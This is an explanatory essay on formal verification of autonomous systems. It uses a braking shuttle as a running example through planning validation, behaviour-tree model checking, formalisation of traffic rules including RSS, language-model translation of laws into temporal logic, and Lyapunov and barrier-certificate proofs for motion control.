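# Formal models in autonomous systems: which software components have them, and where verification effort should go

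## What formal verification needs, and the kinds of software in an autonomous system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computation to show that a program, or a model of it, meets an exact statement of what it should do. Aviation, railways and nuclear plants already depend on certified software, and certification there can include formal verification. Autonomous systems are newer to formal verification and harder to verify. An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless shuttle or a survey drone, that uses its own sensing to decide how to reach a goal in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. A robot on an assembly line does not qualify. As Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, the plant controls the conditions such a robot will meet, so engineers can predict its behaviour in advance.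 Engineers cannot predict how an autonomous vehicle will behave on a public road, where situations vary too much for testing to cover them all.

A small passenger shuttle driving at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) must stop when a pedestrian steps into its path. If the brakes act half a second after the pedestrian comes into view, the shuttle covers 8 × 0.5 = 4 m before it begins to slow. If they then slow it at 4 m/s², it covers another 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 m, so it needs 12 m in total. Proving that a real shuttle always stops within 12 m is far harder than this calculation, because each number in it depends on hardware or software behaving as expected.

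### Models and specifications

A proof about the shuttle needs a formal model and a specification. A formal model is a description of behaviour with exact mathematical meaning, such as an automaton or a set of differential equations. The shuttle's model is two equations, dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −a, where x is the distance travelled, v the speed and a the deceleration from braking. The value of a is zero for the first 0.5 s and 4 m/s² from then until v reaches zero. A specification is an exact statement of what the shuttle must do, for instance that x never reaches d, the distance to the pedestrian. In this model, the shuttle meets the specification if and only if d is greater than 12 m. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a language for exact statements about how things change over time, such as "the door never opens while the vehicle is moving".

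The literature does not always distinguish a model from a specification. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) at one point uses "specification" for the description of the system as well as for its desired properties. The distinction is useful because a component can have one without the other. A neural network that picks out pedestrians in camera images has an exact model, because it is a fixed arithmetic function of the pixels and its developers have every coefficient. But they have no formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so they have no exact specification to prove the network against. The door has a complete one-line specification, even if its controller is a sealed unit from a supplier and nobody outside that company has a model of it. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025)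 surveyed 181 research papers and found that most formalised both the system and its properties, but some formalised only the system and others only the properties.

A specification can be flawed. *Verifying Autonomous Robots* (Dixon, 2020) distinguishes verification ("Are we building the system right?") from validation ("Are we building the right system?"), and a proof addresses only the first. A specification's rules can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that Singapore's driving handbooks recommend a one-metre gap when passing a parked car but forbid crossing a solid double white line. In a narrow lane, a vehicle cannot pass a badly parked car without violating one of these rules, so a verification tool given both would correctly reject any vehicle that tried.

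### How the tools reach a verdict

Model checking is the most popular method. Azaiez and colleagues counted 130 uses of it in their 181 papers, compared with 18 of theorem proving. A model checker automatically follows every possible transition from a model's initial state until it finds no new states. If some sequence of steps breaks the specification, the tool prints that sequence as a counterexample. The number of states can grow very quickly, since ten components with ten states each can combine into ten billion states. Azaiez and colleagues suspect that this problem, called state-space explosion, is one reason theorem proving has been becoming more common.

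Theorem proving uses a proof instead of a search. A person derives the specification from the model by rules of logic, with software that checks each step and fills in the routine ones. One proof can cover infinitely many cases. For the shuttle, a short theorem gives the stopping distance as vτ + v²/(2a) for every speed v, reaction time τ and constant braking rate a. A model checker would need a finite list of values or an abstraction that stands in for them. Theorem proving is laborious because somebody has to find the proof.

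Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state a system can reach, then checks that the set contains no unsafe state. It suits quantities that engineers know only within limits. If the shuttle's speed can drift up to 8.2 m/s and its braking can fall to 3.5 m/s², the farthest stopping point is 8.2 × 0.5 + 8.2²/(2 × 3.5), or about 13.7 m. The set then includes hitting a pedestrian at 13 m, although a shuttle with the nominal figures would stop before reaching them. For complicated systems the computed set is usually somewhat larger than the true one, so a passed check still holds for the model, but a failed check may be a false alarm. The method also extends to hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions (brake or keep going) with continuous motion. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe an underwater pipe-inspection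 vehicle whose developers run reachability analysis during the mission to account for uncertainty about its surroundings.

### Layers, and how real systems blur them

Engineers usually describe the software of an autonomous system in layers. Perception turns raw sensor data into objects and positions. Control computes the brake, throttle and steering commands that keep the vehicle on a path. Deliberation software plans, chooses actions, supervises their execution and diagnoses problems. Functional modules are the programs below deliberation that read sensors, process data, localise the robot or drive its actuators.

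Those definitions overlap, since much of perception and control runs inside functional modules. Different teams also divide the system differently. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a typical car in two blocks, perception with localisation and planning with control. They split planning into a mission planner for the route, a behavioural planner for local choices such as whether to enter a junction, and a trajectory planner, but note that names and duties vary between implementations. Acting sits between planning and the hardware, and involves carrying out a plan online while things go wrong. In *Proskill*, Félix Ingrand (2024) treats acting as a layer with its own programming languages, but he also lists systems such as IDEA and T-ReX that merge it with planning.

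Minnie, a robot at the LAAS-CNRS research laboratory in Toulouse, shows how verifying one component can depend on another. It patrols a car park on a four-wheeled Segway base and can reach 8 m/s. Its lidar, a spinning laser scanner, takes a tenth of a second per scan, and at 5 m/s the robot moves 50 cm in that time (Ingrand, 2019, *Verification of Autonomous Robots*). The lidar module must therefore use position estimates from the localisation module to correct the scan point by point. An error in localisation becomes an error in perception, so verifying the lidar module requires assumptions about the localisation module.

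### Ingrand's five classes of component

Layers describe what software does, but for verification it is at least as useful to know what kind of description the software comes with. *Recent Trends in Formal Validation and Verification of Autonomous Robots Software* (Ingrand, 2019) starts by observing that the availability of formal models varies greatly with the type of component, then discusses where verification effort should go. Ingrand had already sorted components into five classes on this basis in a 2018 talk in Paris, *Validation and Verification of Autonomous Systems*.

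Some components have formal models because they cannot work without them. To search for a sequence of actions, a planner needs an exact description of what each action requires and changes. Ingrand's example is IxTeT, a planner that reasons about time. His laboratory carried IxTeT's action models over to UPPAAL-TiGA, a model-checking tool for timed systems, and used the result for both planning and execution. In 2018 he judged components of this kind "mostly OK" for formal verification. He is less optimistic about acting in the later *Proskill*, where he reviews the languages that robots use for it and finds that many have no systematic translation into a formal framework. He calls earlier attempts to verify programs in two of them, PRS and TDL, mostly theoretical.

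Learned components get their behaviour from training on data. The pipe-inspection vehicle has one, a neural network that labels regions of sonar images. Farrell and colleagues report that its developers have done some verification on it. In 2018, Ingrand thought that formal models of learned components were hard to extract but worth attempting.

A third kind of component comes with a software-engineering specification that a tool can turn into a formal model. "Specification" here means a description of how the component is put together, which does not necessarily say what the component must achieve. One example is Minnie's SafetyPilot module, which runs every 50 ms and offers a service called StopIfObstacle. Its programmers declared its services, data ports and timing in GenoM, a language for robot modules. *GenoM3 Templates* (2018) describes how the specification used to generate the module's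 code can also be used to generate formal models.

Other programmers write in a formal language from the start. Ingrand names SCADE and Orccad, a robot-programming environment built on the language Esterel, and cites a flight management system for an unmanned aircraft as one application. Esterel is a synchronous language, which means it treats computation and communication as instantaneous. This simplification gives each program an exact mathematical meaning, so a checker can work on the program itself.

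The remaining software is ordinary code with no model, so somebody has to build one afterwards. The German project SAMS did this for a program that computes the zone a driverless factory vehicle needs for braking. If an obstacle appears inside the zone, the vehicle stops. The team annotated the C code with conditions stating what each function assumes and delivers, then proved them with the theorem prover Isabelle. Ingrand calls the method very tedious, since every function in the proof needs annotations. But certifiers approved the program for safety integrity level 3 of the standard IEC 61508, one level above what such vehicles typically need.

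The classes overlap somewhat. For example, a program in Proskill, a language Ingrand proposed in 2024, could go in the third class or the fourth. It looks to the programmer like ordinary robot scripting, but a tool translates it completely into a formal language, and the drone runs the translated model.

### What a proof about the shuttle would have to cover

Ingrand's 2018 talk also includes a shuttle, with a list of properties to verify. One is "Stop in time when an obstacle has been detected". A shuttle that never detects a pedestrian satisfies this property, because it is only required to stop after a detection. Passengers and pedestrians care whether the shuttle stops in time for any obstacle, detected or not, and that depends on almost every component on board.

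A proof first needs a model of perception. The shuttle must detect the pedestrian at 12 m or more, so the model must cover what the sensors return from a person at that distance, in rain or at dusk, and how the detector interprets those returns. Meeting the half-second limit depends mainly on the functional modules. On Minnie, for example, a full lidar scan takes 100 ms, the task that assembles the scan runs every 10 ms, and the safety pilot and motor module each run every 50 ms. If the data just misses its slot at each stage, scanning and waiting can take up to 210 ms, not counting computation or the brakes' own delay. Each additional tenth of a second adds 0.8 m to the stopping distance.

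The 4 m/s² deceleration depends on control, the brakes, the tyres and the road. On a surface that allows only 2 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 16 m and the total stopping distance becomes 20 m. Deliberation also needs a model, at least to show that no plan, retry or recovery routine can override a request to stop. The pedestrian needs a model too, because stopping takes 2.5 s even at 4 m/s², and a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m in that time, enough to go from the pavement to the middle of the lane. No software can stop the shuttle in time if someone steps out 5 m ahead, so the specification has to define the permitted assumptions about people.

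Separate proofs for these components would not automatically amount to a proof for the shuttle. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car with a trajectory planner, a safety system that braked hard when the car strayed from its path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism. Each component was simple individually, but in a tight turn facing a concrete barrier, the steering limit pushed the car off its path, the safety system slowed it down, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Later analysis attributed the problem to an unlucky choice of parameters and found no inherent flaw in the software design. Leahy and colleagues see a more general difficulty in carrying a result from one level of the system to the next, because a rule about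 pedestrians means different things for sensor signals, for decisions and for the motion that follows. They consider verification at any single level easier.

### Availability, adequacy and usability

Ingrand concluded in 2018, "When there are models… there is hope!" Besides being available, a model should be adequate and usable. It is available if somebody has it or can derive it from what they have. It is adequate if it matches the real component and its surroundings closely enough for the property being checked. It is usable if a tool can analyse it within the limits on time and memory.

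A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. The equations for the shuttle are available to anyone and easy to analyse, but they are wrong on an icy road, so the proof of 12 m no longer applies there. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that a formal guarantee is about the model and not about the actual system. A model can also become inadequate after deployment, as brakes wear or a town changes its streets, and Leahy and colleagues count detecting this among the open problems. Good evidence of adequacy is often partial. According to *Decisional Architectures*, a page on LAAS's research, the formal models that the laboratory now generates for its robot modules behave so much like the ordinary code that the team cannot tell them apart when they run on the robots. This is strong evidence that the models match the software, but it doesn't show whether a model of the road is adequate.

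The usability of verification tools can be hard to predict. For a robot belonging to ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, the model checker UPPAAL proved that the navigation module issues the robot's current position as its new target within 202.5 ms of a request to stop navigating. The check took 442 seconds and about a gigabyte of memory, which is modest for a proof. Ingrand also reported complete models of robot modules in another framework, BIP, but called the results from RT D-Finder, BIP's offline analysis tool, disappointing.

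Adequacy and usability tend to conflict, because each detail that makes a model more realistic gives the tool more to analyse. The SAMS team's work on the braking zone explicitly assumed that obstacles stand still, because moving ones were much more complex and still a matter for research. This assumption helped make the proof possible, but it means the result cannot be applied unchanged to a walking pedestrian.

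## Planning and decision-making: formal models exist, but may not match the world

A symbolic planner needs a formal description of each action to run, so a model is already available for verifying its plans. These descriptions are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. An action that takes time can also have invariants, which must hold while it runs.

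One of the shuttle's actions might look like this in simplified notation:

```
drive(library, station)      lasts 60 to 90 s
  at the start   requires    at(library), doors-closed
                 removes     at(library)
  throughout     requires    doors-closed
  at the end     adds        at(station)
```

The shuttle also needs actions for closing and opening its doors, each taking 4 s. Closing adds doors-closed at the end of the action, and opening removes it at the start.

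### Checking a plan

Suppose the planner proposes closing the doors at 0 s, driving from 5 s to 85 s, and opening the doors at 86 s. A plan validator is a separate program, much simpler than the planner, that steps through a plan like this and accepts or rejects it. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, define exactly which plans it should accept. At every moment when an action starts or ends, the preconditions of that start or end must hold, and so must the invariants of all actions still running. Two events at the same moment must not interfere, for example by one changing a fact that the other requires. The next state is then

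new state = (old state − removed facts) ∪ added facts

and the plan is valid if every check succeeds and the goal holds in the last state.

The validator accepts the shuttle's plan. It would reject the plan if the shuttle started driving one second earlier, at 4 s, just as the doors finish closing, because the end of one action changes a fact that the start of the other requires. It would also reject a plan that opened the doors from 80 s to 84 s, because the shuttle is still driving at 84 s and the invariant no longer holds.

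Validators can have bugs too, and PDDL itself is ambiguous in places. For example, it lets a modeller give an object "either" of several types, which people have interpreted in more than one way. VAL, the validator that most planning competitions use, is a C++ program that is hard to check by eye against such a complicated language. Abdulaziz and Koller wrote their definition of PDDL in the theorem prover Isabelle and proved that their own validator implements it. With a validator like that, the planner can be complicated and untrustworthy, because the validator will reject a bad plan.

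Showing that no plan exists is much harder than showing that one does, because a plan can be checked by stepping through it, while evidence that every possible plan fails can be exponentially long. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, translate the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A fast but unverified model checker searches the network and produces a certificate, which a verified program then checks. The translation is complicated enough that mistakes in it could go unnoticed, so Wang and Abdulaziz also proved it correct in Isabelle.

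Engineers can also use this to check safety. If they set the goal to a state they want to rule out, such as a shuttle stranded at the library with an empty battery, a certificate that no plan exists proves that the state is unreachable in the action model. But the method covers only part of PDDL. Standard timed automata cannot represent quantities that change continuously or durations that depend on the current state, so the battery would have to drain in whole-number steps, and the driving time could not depend on the number of passengers.

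### Verifying an agent's choices

Some systems choose their next action with an agent program instead of searching for a whole plan. In the belief-desire-intention style, the program stores beliefs (facts it currently treats as true), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (goals it is pursuing now), along with rules for what to do in each situation. A "belief" here is a database entry, usually added by other software.

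In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes how to model-check such programs. The smallest example has one rule to stop if there is an obstacle and another to follow the path if there is one. The property to prove is that the agent will try to stop if it believes there is an obstacle. Other software has already reduced the sensor data to two yes-or-no facts, so the checker needs to explore only four cases. If the programmer has given the path rule the higher priority, the checker finds the case with both an obstacle and a path, in which the agent drives on. Dennis says this kind of mistake, where several things happen at once and the priorities are wrong, is typical of what the method catches.

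The checker works on the agent program itself, so there is no separate model of the program that could be wrong. But the checker still needs a model of the program's environment, and the safest choice is to let any combination of facts arrive at any time. For a cruise control with four facts (safe to accelerate, at the speed limit, driver braking, driver accelerating), this means 16 combinations after every action. Dennis reports that checking one property this way took 4,906 states and 32 minutes. With the assumptions that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe, the check took 1,677 states and about 8 minutes.

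The second assumption is rather optimistic about drivers. To test what happens when it fails, the researchers removed the part of the program that overrides a driver who accelerates unsafely. The weakened program was wrong in the unrestricted environment, but it still passed verification under the assumption. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a runtime monitor detected that the assumption had failed, which the proof alone would not have revealed.

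Verifying the agent in either environment does not establish whether its beliefs are true. If perception misses an obstacle, the agent can hit it without violating the property, as with the shuttle's rule about detected obstacles. The proof does establish that the decision-making is not at fault, which is useful to know after an accident and helps engineers decide where else to look. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), lists applications of agent model checking to a pilotless aircraft, a satellite and a rescue scenario.

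Properties that involve several vehicles or timing need more than this. Dennis describes a platoon in which cars follow a human-driven lead vehicle and ask its permission to join. Model checking showed that a car never starts to join unless it believes it has received confirmation. The agent checker's property language could not express how long joining takes, so the team built a simpler automaton of the agent and checked the timing in UPPAAL. That automaton leaves out many edge cases, such as an agreement that nobody requested, so the two results apply to slightly different versions of the agent.

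### Behaviour trees and skills

Many robots now use behaviour trees to carry out a plan or a chosen action. The tree runs in ticks. On each tick, control passes down from the root through nodes that each return success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a fallback node runs them in order until one succeeds. The leaves test conditions or send commands, such as "take off".

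In *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, Ingrand (2025) automatically translates behavior trees into Fiacre, a formal language for systems with timing. One example tree, for a drone that surveys an area, has 38 nodes and two variables (battery level and flight level). It produced about 49 million distinct states, which took an hour and 16 minutes to compute. The model checker then proved, among other things, that the drone attempts to land if the battery is critical or localisation fails, and that it flies no higher than 6 m.

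The height result covers only the height that the tree requests. The formula checks that the flight level never exceeds 3, but the program had already declared the level to be a number from 0 to 3. The survey commands send the drone to a height in metres of twice the flight level, so they never request more than 6 m, though a gust of wind could still lift the drone higher.

The battery result has a more serious gap. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, rebuilt the drone's tree in their own verification tool and found that the drone can fail to land when its battery is critical. The tree checks the battery and, if it is low, sends the drone to a charging station. The flight takes many ticks, so the command reports "running". The sequence node above it has memory, so on the next tick it resumes the running command and skips the battery check. If the battery falls from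 low to critical on the way, the tree never orders a landing.

This does not contradict Ingrand's proof. His formula applies only when the battery is critical and a particular node of the tree has completed, so it does not cover a battery that runs down while the tree is skipping its checks. The rebuilt tree is also only a close equivalent, because the two tools follow behaviour-tree libraries that treat memory differently. Even so, Serbinowska and colleagues conclude that the flaw is in the tree and that the Fiacre tools could in principle have found it. They credit the discovery to their tool's speed. It compresses each tick into a single step, so checking another property takes little time and people check more of them. On a test tree with 263 nodes, this reduced one check from 53 seconds to 0.11.

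The compression relies on the environment changing only between ticks. This is a mild assumption if ticks are short, as in Ingrand's experiments, where each lasts 100 ms.

Proskill, Ingrand's language for programming robot skills, looks more like a planner's action model. Its takeoff skill requires the drone to be on the ground and not moving, with a good battery and valid localisation. While the drone climbs, an invariant requires that the battery not become critical. Takeoff must last between one and three seconds and can end in success, failure on the ground or an emergency in the air. In the Fiacre translation, the model checker tries every outcome at every permitted time, and allows battery level and localisation to change at any moment.

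Verification this thorough takes a lot of computing time. Ingrand reports that the state space of one drone mission took 112 hours to build and had about 1.5 billion states. He had earlier produced Fiacre models of the functional modules as well, but thinks that verifying both together is unlikely to work, since each alone already comes close to state explosion. Some of the results surprised him at first. For example, the mission could exceed its time limit because one step sets no limit on how long the drone waits for valid localisation.

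This model represents perception with a few labels, such as valid, coarse or invalid for localisation. On the real drone, other software chooses the localisation label based on how uncertain the position estimate is, and the proof assumes that choice is correct. If the estimate is wrong but its reported uncertainty is low, the model treats localisation as valid and every proof still goes through. Ingrand acknowledges that Proskill does little to handle uncertainty. Statistical model checking could handle probabilities, but it samples possible runs, so it provides statistical evidence rather than a proof like Proskill's.

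### Writing down the rules of the road

A robot's mission rules can be whatever its programmers decide. A road vehicle also has to obey laws that legislators wrote for people. A rule about red lights might become, in temporal logic,

always (red → (not crossing until green))

Even this short formula is easy to get wrong. In standard temporal logic, "p until q" requires q to happen eventually, so a shuttle that waits at the line violates the formula if the light is broken and stays red forever. Engineers who don't want this use a weaker "until" that permits waiting forever.

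*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys work on formalising traffic rules. Researchers have formalised German motorway rules on following distance and overtaking, then rules for right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions. Some have used Isabelle to prove results about safe distances. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous quantities, can also measure how well a vehicle complies, so that keeping 5 m more than the required gap scores better than keeping 1 m more. Most projects cover only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving, because formalising all of it is laborious.

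Other logics can describe where vehicles are as well as when things happen. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, divide the road into a grid and add operators for the cells in front, behind, left and right. They can also name a position and refer back to it later, for example to say that a car is still where it was one step ago. They model-checked scenarios of following, crossing, overtaking and platooning. A grid suits questions such as which lane to use and who is ahead of whom, but it has no exact distances or speeds, so the authors intend it for high-level planning and suggest uses such as generating test cases. (Other researchers state driving rules over scene graphs, which record relationships between detected objects.)

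Exact distances are the strength of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the company Mobileye published in 2017. RSS turns ideas such as "a safe gap" into formulas. Its following distance comes from imagining a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it possibly can. The car behind takes a response time τ to react, and in the worst case accelerates throughout that time, then brakes at no less than some guaranteed rate. The gap must be large enough that the rear car still stops in time:

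d = vτ + ½pτ² + (v + pτ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, p is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response, b is the minimum braking it will apply afterwards, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

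The result is sensitive to numbers that someone must choose. If the front car can brake at only 4 m/s², its stopping distance doubles to 50 m and the required gap falls to 15.4 m, so 25 m of the original gap comes from one assumption about how hard that car can brake. If the response takes one second, the original gap grows to 56.5 m. Cautious values throughout would produce gaps that other drivers constantly cut into, but with typical values the rule would fail in the emergencies it is meant to handle.

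RSS also assumes that the vehicle has correct values for both speeds and the gap between the cars. Under these assumptions, a car that keeps the distance and brakes when required will not hit the car in front. Another car can still hit it from behind. RSS allows this because it is meant to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident. Proving that a real controller achieves the required braking is a control problem because it involves continuous motion.

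### Rules that resist formalisation

RSS gives a precise meaning to one kind of reasonable conduct, but much of traffic law still depends on words such as "reasonable", "sufficient" or "when safe". Legislators often choose such words deliberately so that courts can apply them to situations the law does not list. A formula, however, needs a threshold or a list. According to Manas and colleagues, any threshold that engineers introduce should be legally defensible. Some projects have lawyers validate the formal rules, but the lawyers can only give an opinion about how a court would decide.

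Exceptions cause a different problem. A rule against crossing a solid line may have exceptions for obstructions, police directions and making way for an ambulance, some of them in other sections of the law. If the formula leaves one out, a vehicle verified against it will behave wrongly in that situation. Some early researchers used deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, because it allows a vehicle to violate an obligation for a good reason.

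Rules can also conflict, as the two about passing a parked car do in Singapore's narrow lane. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance so that the vehicle breaks the less important one. This removes the deadlock, and a verifier can check that the vehicle never breaks a rule unless a higher-ranked one requires it. But the ranking is a moral and legal judgement, and putting a hundred rules in order is much harder than agreeing that avoiding a collision matters more than staying in the centre of the lane.

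### Language models as translators

Encoding laws by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. In *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), language models write four candidate formulas for each English sentence. Software turns each candidate into an automaton and finds sequences of events that some candidates permit and others forbid. Separate language-model calls judge whether the original sentence permits each sequence, and the models that wrote the formulas revise them until they mostly agree.

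On four existing benchmarks, this method produced a formula equivalent to the reference answer for between 75.8% and 94.1% of sentences. Many of the errors were different readings of ambiguous English. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" may or may not forbid visiting B before A. When Saha and colleagues removed sentences with this kind of ambiguity from the two benchmarks that had them, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 96.4% on one and from 75.8% to 100% on the other. Simply prompting the same language models with five examples did almost as well, at 93.4% and 97.4%. The older benchmarks had other defects too. In one, 76% of the test items also appeared in the training data.

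Those sentences are short, averaging nine words in the benchmark of robot instructions, whereas a section of Virginia's driving law averages 273. The four first attempts had the same meaning 87% of the time for the robot instructions, but 25% of the time for the Virginia sections.

After revision, 107 of the 108 Virginia sections produced a stable formula, one of which was trivially true. Saha and colleagues had no reference answers for the other 106, so they generated one sequence of events that each formula forbids and asked human reviewers whether it broke the law. The reviewers said it did for 89 formulas (84%). This test is weak because a formula passes if that one sequence is illegal, even if the formula permits other illegal sequences or forbids many legal ones. The 84% is therefore closer to an upper bound on accuracy than to a measure of it, although the reviewers were told to be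 conservative and may have failed a few correct formulas.

In one of the paper's examples, a section of the Virginia code tells drivers to do something "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". The generated formula replaces this with "eventually", which a driver who waited ten minutes would satisfy. The paper counts the formula among the method's successes, and it does capture the order of events, but it omits the urgency.

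The language models in these experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, were not the strongest available by late 2026. Better ones would probably score higher, but they would still face ambiguous sentences, and somebody would still have to decide whether each formula matches the law's meaning. The formulas also need a vocabulary of basic facts, such as whether the vehicle is off the road. Another language model produced 352 of these for the Virginia rules, and on a real car the perception software would have to determine whether each one is true.

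Another option is to have a language model interpret the law while the car is driving, instead of using a formula. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that looks up the relevant law and has a language model advise the planner, for instance to stop when a school bus has its lights flashing. This handles vague wording and local differences better than a formula does, and the model can explain its advice. But it makes verification harder, because there is no formal rule to check the car's behaviour against.

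A language model could also write action models in PDDL, but the automata comparison would not be enough to check them. It can show that two candidates differ on how long a drive takes or what it requires, but someone then has to check the shuttle itself to find out which is right.

### How much of planning has an adequate model

Ingrand's 2018 judgement that planners were "mostly OK" for formal verification holds up well for symbolic planners in terms of the availability and usability of their formal models. But plan validation cannot establish whether those models describe the world adequately. If roadworks double the driving time between the library and the station, or the door sensor reports closed doors when a bag is stuck in them, the validator will still accept plans that fail.

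A planner's action model is also deliberately incomplete. Ingrand distinguishes descriptive models, which specify what an action requires and changes, from operational models, which specify how to perform it. The planner needs only a descriptive model, so an action such as drive(library, station) leaves out junctions, pedestrians and braking, where most of the danger lies. Execution software can detect some mismatches between the model and the world. For example, Proskill reports an error if a drone's takeoff lasts less than one second or more than three, which may indicate a fault in the model or in the drone.

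Much of the planning in a vehicle isn't symbolic. To find a path around a parked van, a typical sampling-based planner generates many random positions or short movements, discards those that would hit something, and joins the rest into a route. It has a map, a model of the vehicle's shape and usually one of how it moves, but no list of actions with preconditions and effects. Engineers can still check each trajectory against formal rules, and they can build the rules into a planner that works by optimisation. As Manas and colleagues explain, a rule such as a minimum following distance can be a hard constraint, which every trajectory must satisfy, or a soft one, which penalises trajectories that break it. A soft constraint alone doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will follow the rule, because the trajectory that scores best overall may still break it.

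Learned planners have no action model either, although small ones can be verified exhaustively. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two neural networks to replace an ordinary search algorithm in steering a simulated drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. There are only 10,000 combinations of position and goal, so their tool recorded each network's output for every combination and model-checked the resulting table. Both networks always avoided the obstacles. The network with perfect accuracy on its training data also always reached its goal, but the other, with 99.95% accuracy, kept choosing an action that made no progress in some situations. A shuttle's position, speed and surroundings have far too many combinations for such a table, and the problem is worse for end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into driving commands.

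Planning also depends on what other people will do, which developers usually predict with a model trained on recorded traffic. Such a model may be right nearly always, but a proof needs a limit on what can happen. RSS sets limits by assuming the worst case within stated bounds. For cars following each other, this requires only some extra distance, but it is much more restrictive near pedestrians. Suppose anyone standing a metre from the shuttle's path might step out at 1.5 m/s, which would put them in its way after 0.67 s. The shuttle must either stop before reaching them or pass before they step into its way. With a half-second response and braking of 4 m/s², it can do one or the other from every distance only if its speed is below about 1.3 m/s, which is slower than the pedestrian. To pass a busy pavement at a useful speed, it has to rely on a prediction that most people will stay where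 they are.

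## Motion control: the oldest and strongest models

A car's ability to brake at the rate RSS assumes depends on motion control. Motion control has the best formal models in an autonomous system because they come from physics. Newton's laws give differential equations for how position and speed respond to a force, and engineers can measure the constants on a test track.

Control theory also supplies specifications. One is stability, which means the vehicle returns to its intended speed or path after a disturbance. Another is that the vehicle never leaves a safe set of states, such as those from which it can still stop in time. Engineers can write both as formulas over positions and speeds, without defining what a pedestrian looks like or what a court would consider reasonable.

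### Proofs that avoid solving the equations

Suppose the shuttle's cruise controller holds 8 m/s by correcting its speed in proportion to the error, so that dv/dt = −k(v − 8) for some positive k. To prove this stable, an engineer looks for a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from the target that always shrinks, like the energy of a marble settling in a bowl. Here V = (v − 8)² works, because

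dV/dt = 2(v − 8) × dv/dt = −2k(v − 8)²

which is negative at every speed except 8 m/s. Anyone could solve this particular equation by hand. For most real vehicles nobody can write down a solution, but the Lyapunov argument still works because it needs only the derivative. The hard part is finding a suitable function.

A barrier certificate does the same job for safe sets. It is a function B of the state that is zero or less at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increasing as the system moves (dB/dt ≤ 0). A system that starts at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. For a shuttle braking at rate b with distance D left to the pedestrian, a good choice is B = v² − 2bD. Since dv/dt = −b and dD/dt = −v,

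dB/dt = 2v × (−b) + 2bv = 0

So if v² ≤ 2bD when braking starts, it stays true until the shuttle stops. Past the pedestrian, D would be negative and B positive, so the shuttle cannot get there. At 8 m/s and 4 m/s², the condition requires 8 m, the braking distance from before. (With exactly 8 m, the shuttle stops just touching the pedestrian, so a careful specification uses < instead of ≤.)

### A hybrid proof for the shuttle

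The barrier certificate covers a shuttle that is already braking. A real controller also has to decide when to brake, and it decides only at intervals. This calls for a hybrid model:

```
repeat any number of times:
    choose   a = −b
    or       a = A, but only if a check on D and v succeeds
    then     dD/dt = −v,  dv/dt = a,  for at most ε seconds, while v ≥ 0
```

The model leaves open the choice between braking and accelerating, so a proof about it applies to every controller that accelerates only after a successful check.

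The proof is by induction. It shows that v² ≤ 2bD holds before the first cycle and that each cycle preserves it. The barrier calculation handles the cycles that brake. In a cycle that accelerates, the shuttle gets both closer and faster, and the controller may not be able to intervene for ε seconds. Before accelerating, it must therefore check that

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ D

The first term is the distance needed to brake from the current speed. The expression Aε²/2 + εv is the distance the shuttle covers during the cycle. Multiplying that distance by A/b gives the extra braking distance due to the speed gained, because v² grows by 2A for every metre the shuttle travels while accelerating. With v = 8, b = 4, A = 1 and ε = 0.5, the three parts are 8 m, 4.1 m and 1.0 m, or about 13.2 m in total. If the shuttle only holds its speed (A = 0), the total is 12 m.

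### Robots that steer, and obstacles that move

This check comes from Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016). *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* proves it for robots that also steer, using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. According to *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), researchers had already applied KeYmaera to European train control, motorway lane controllers, aircraft manoeuvres and surgical robots.

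Steering makes the arithmetic much harder because exact positions on a curve involve sines and cosines. Mitsch and colleagues avoided these by proving that the robot stays inside a square around its last position, whichever curve it takes. The prover did 85% of the steps automatically. People supplied the crucial invariants, such as the square, and simplified some of the arithmetic.

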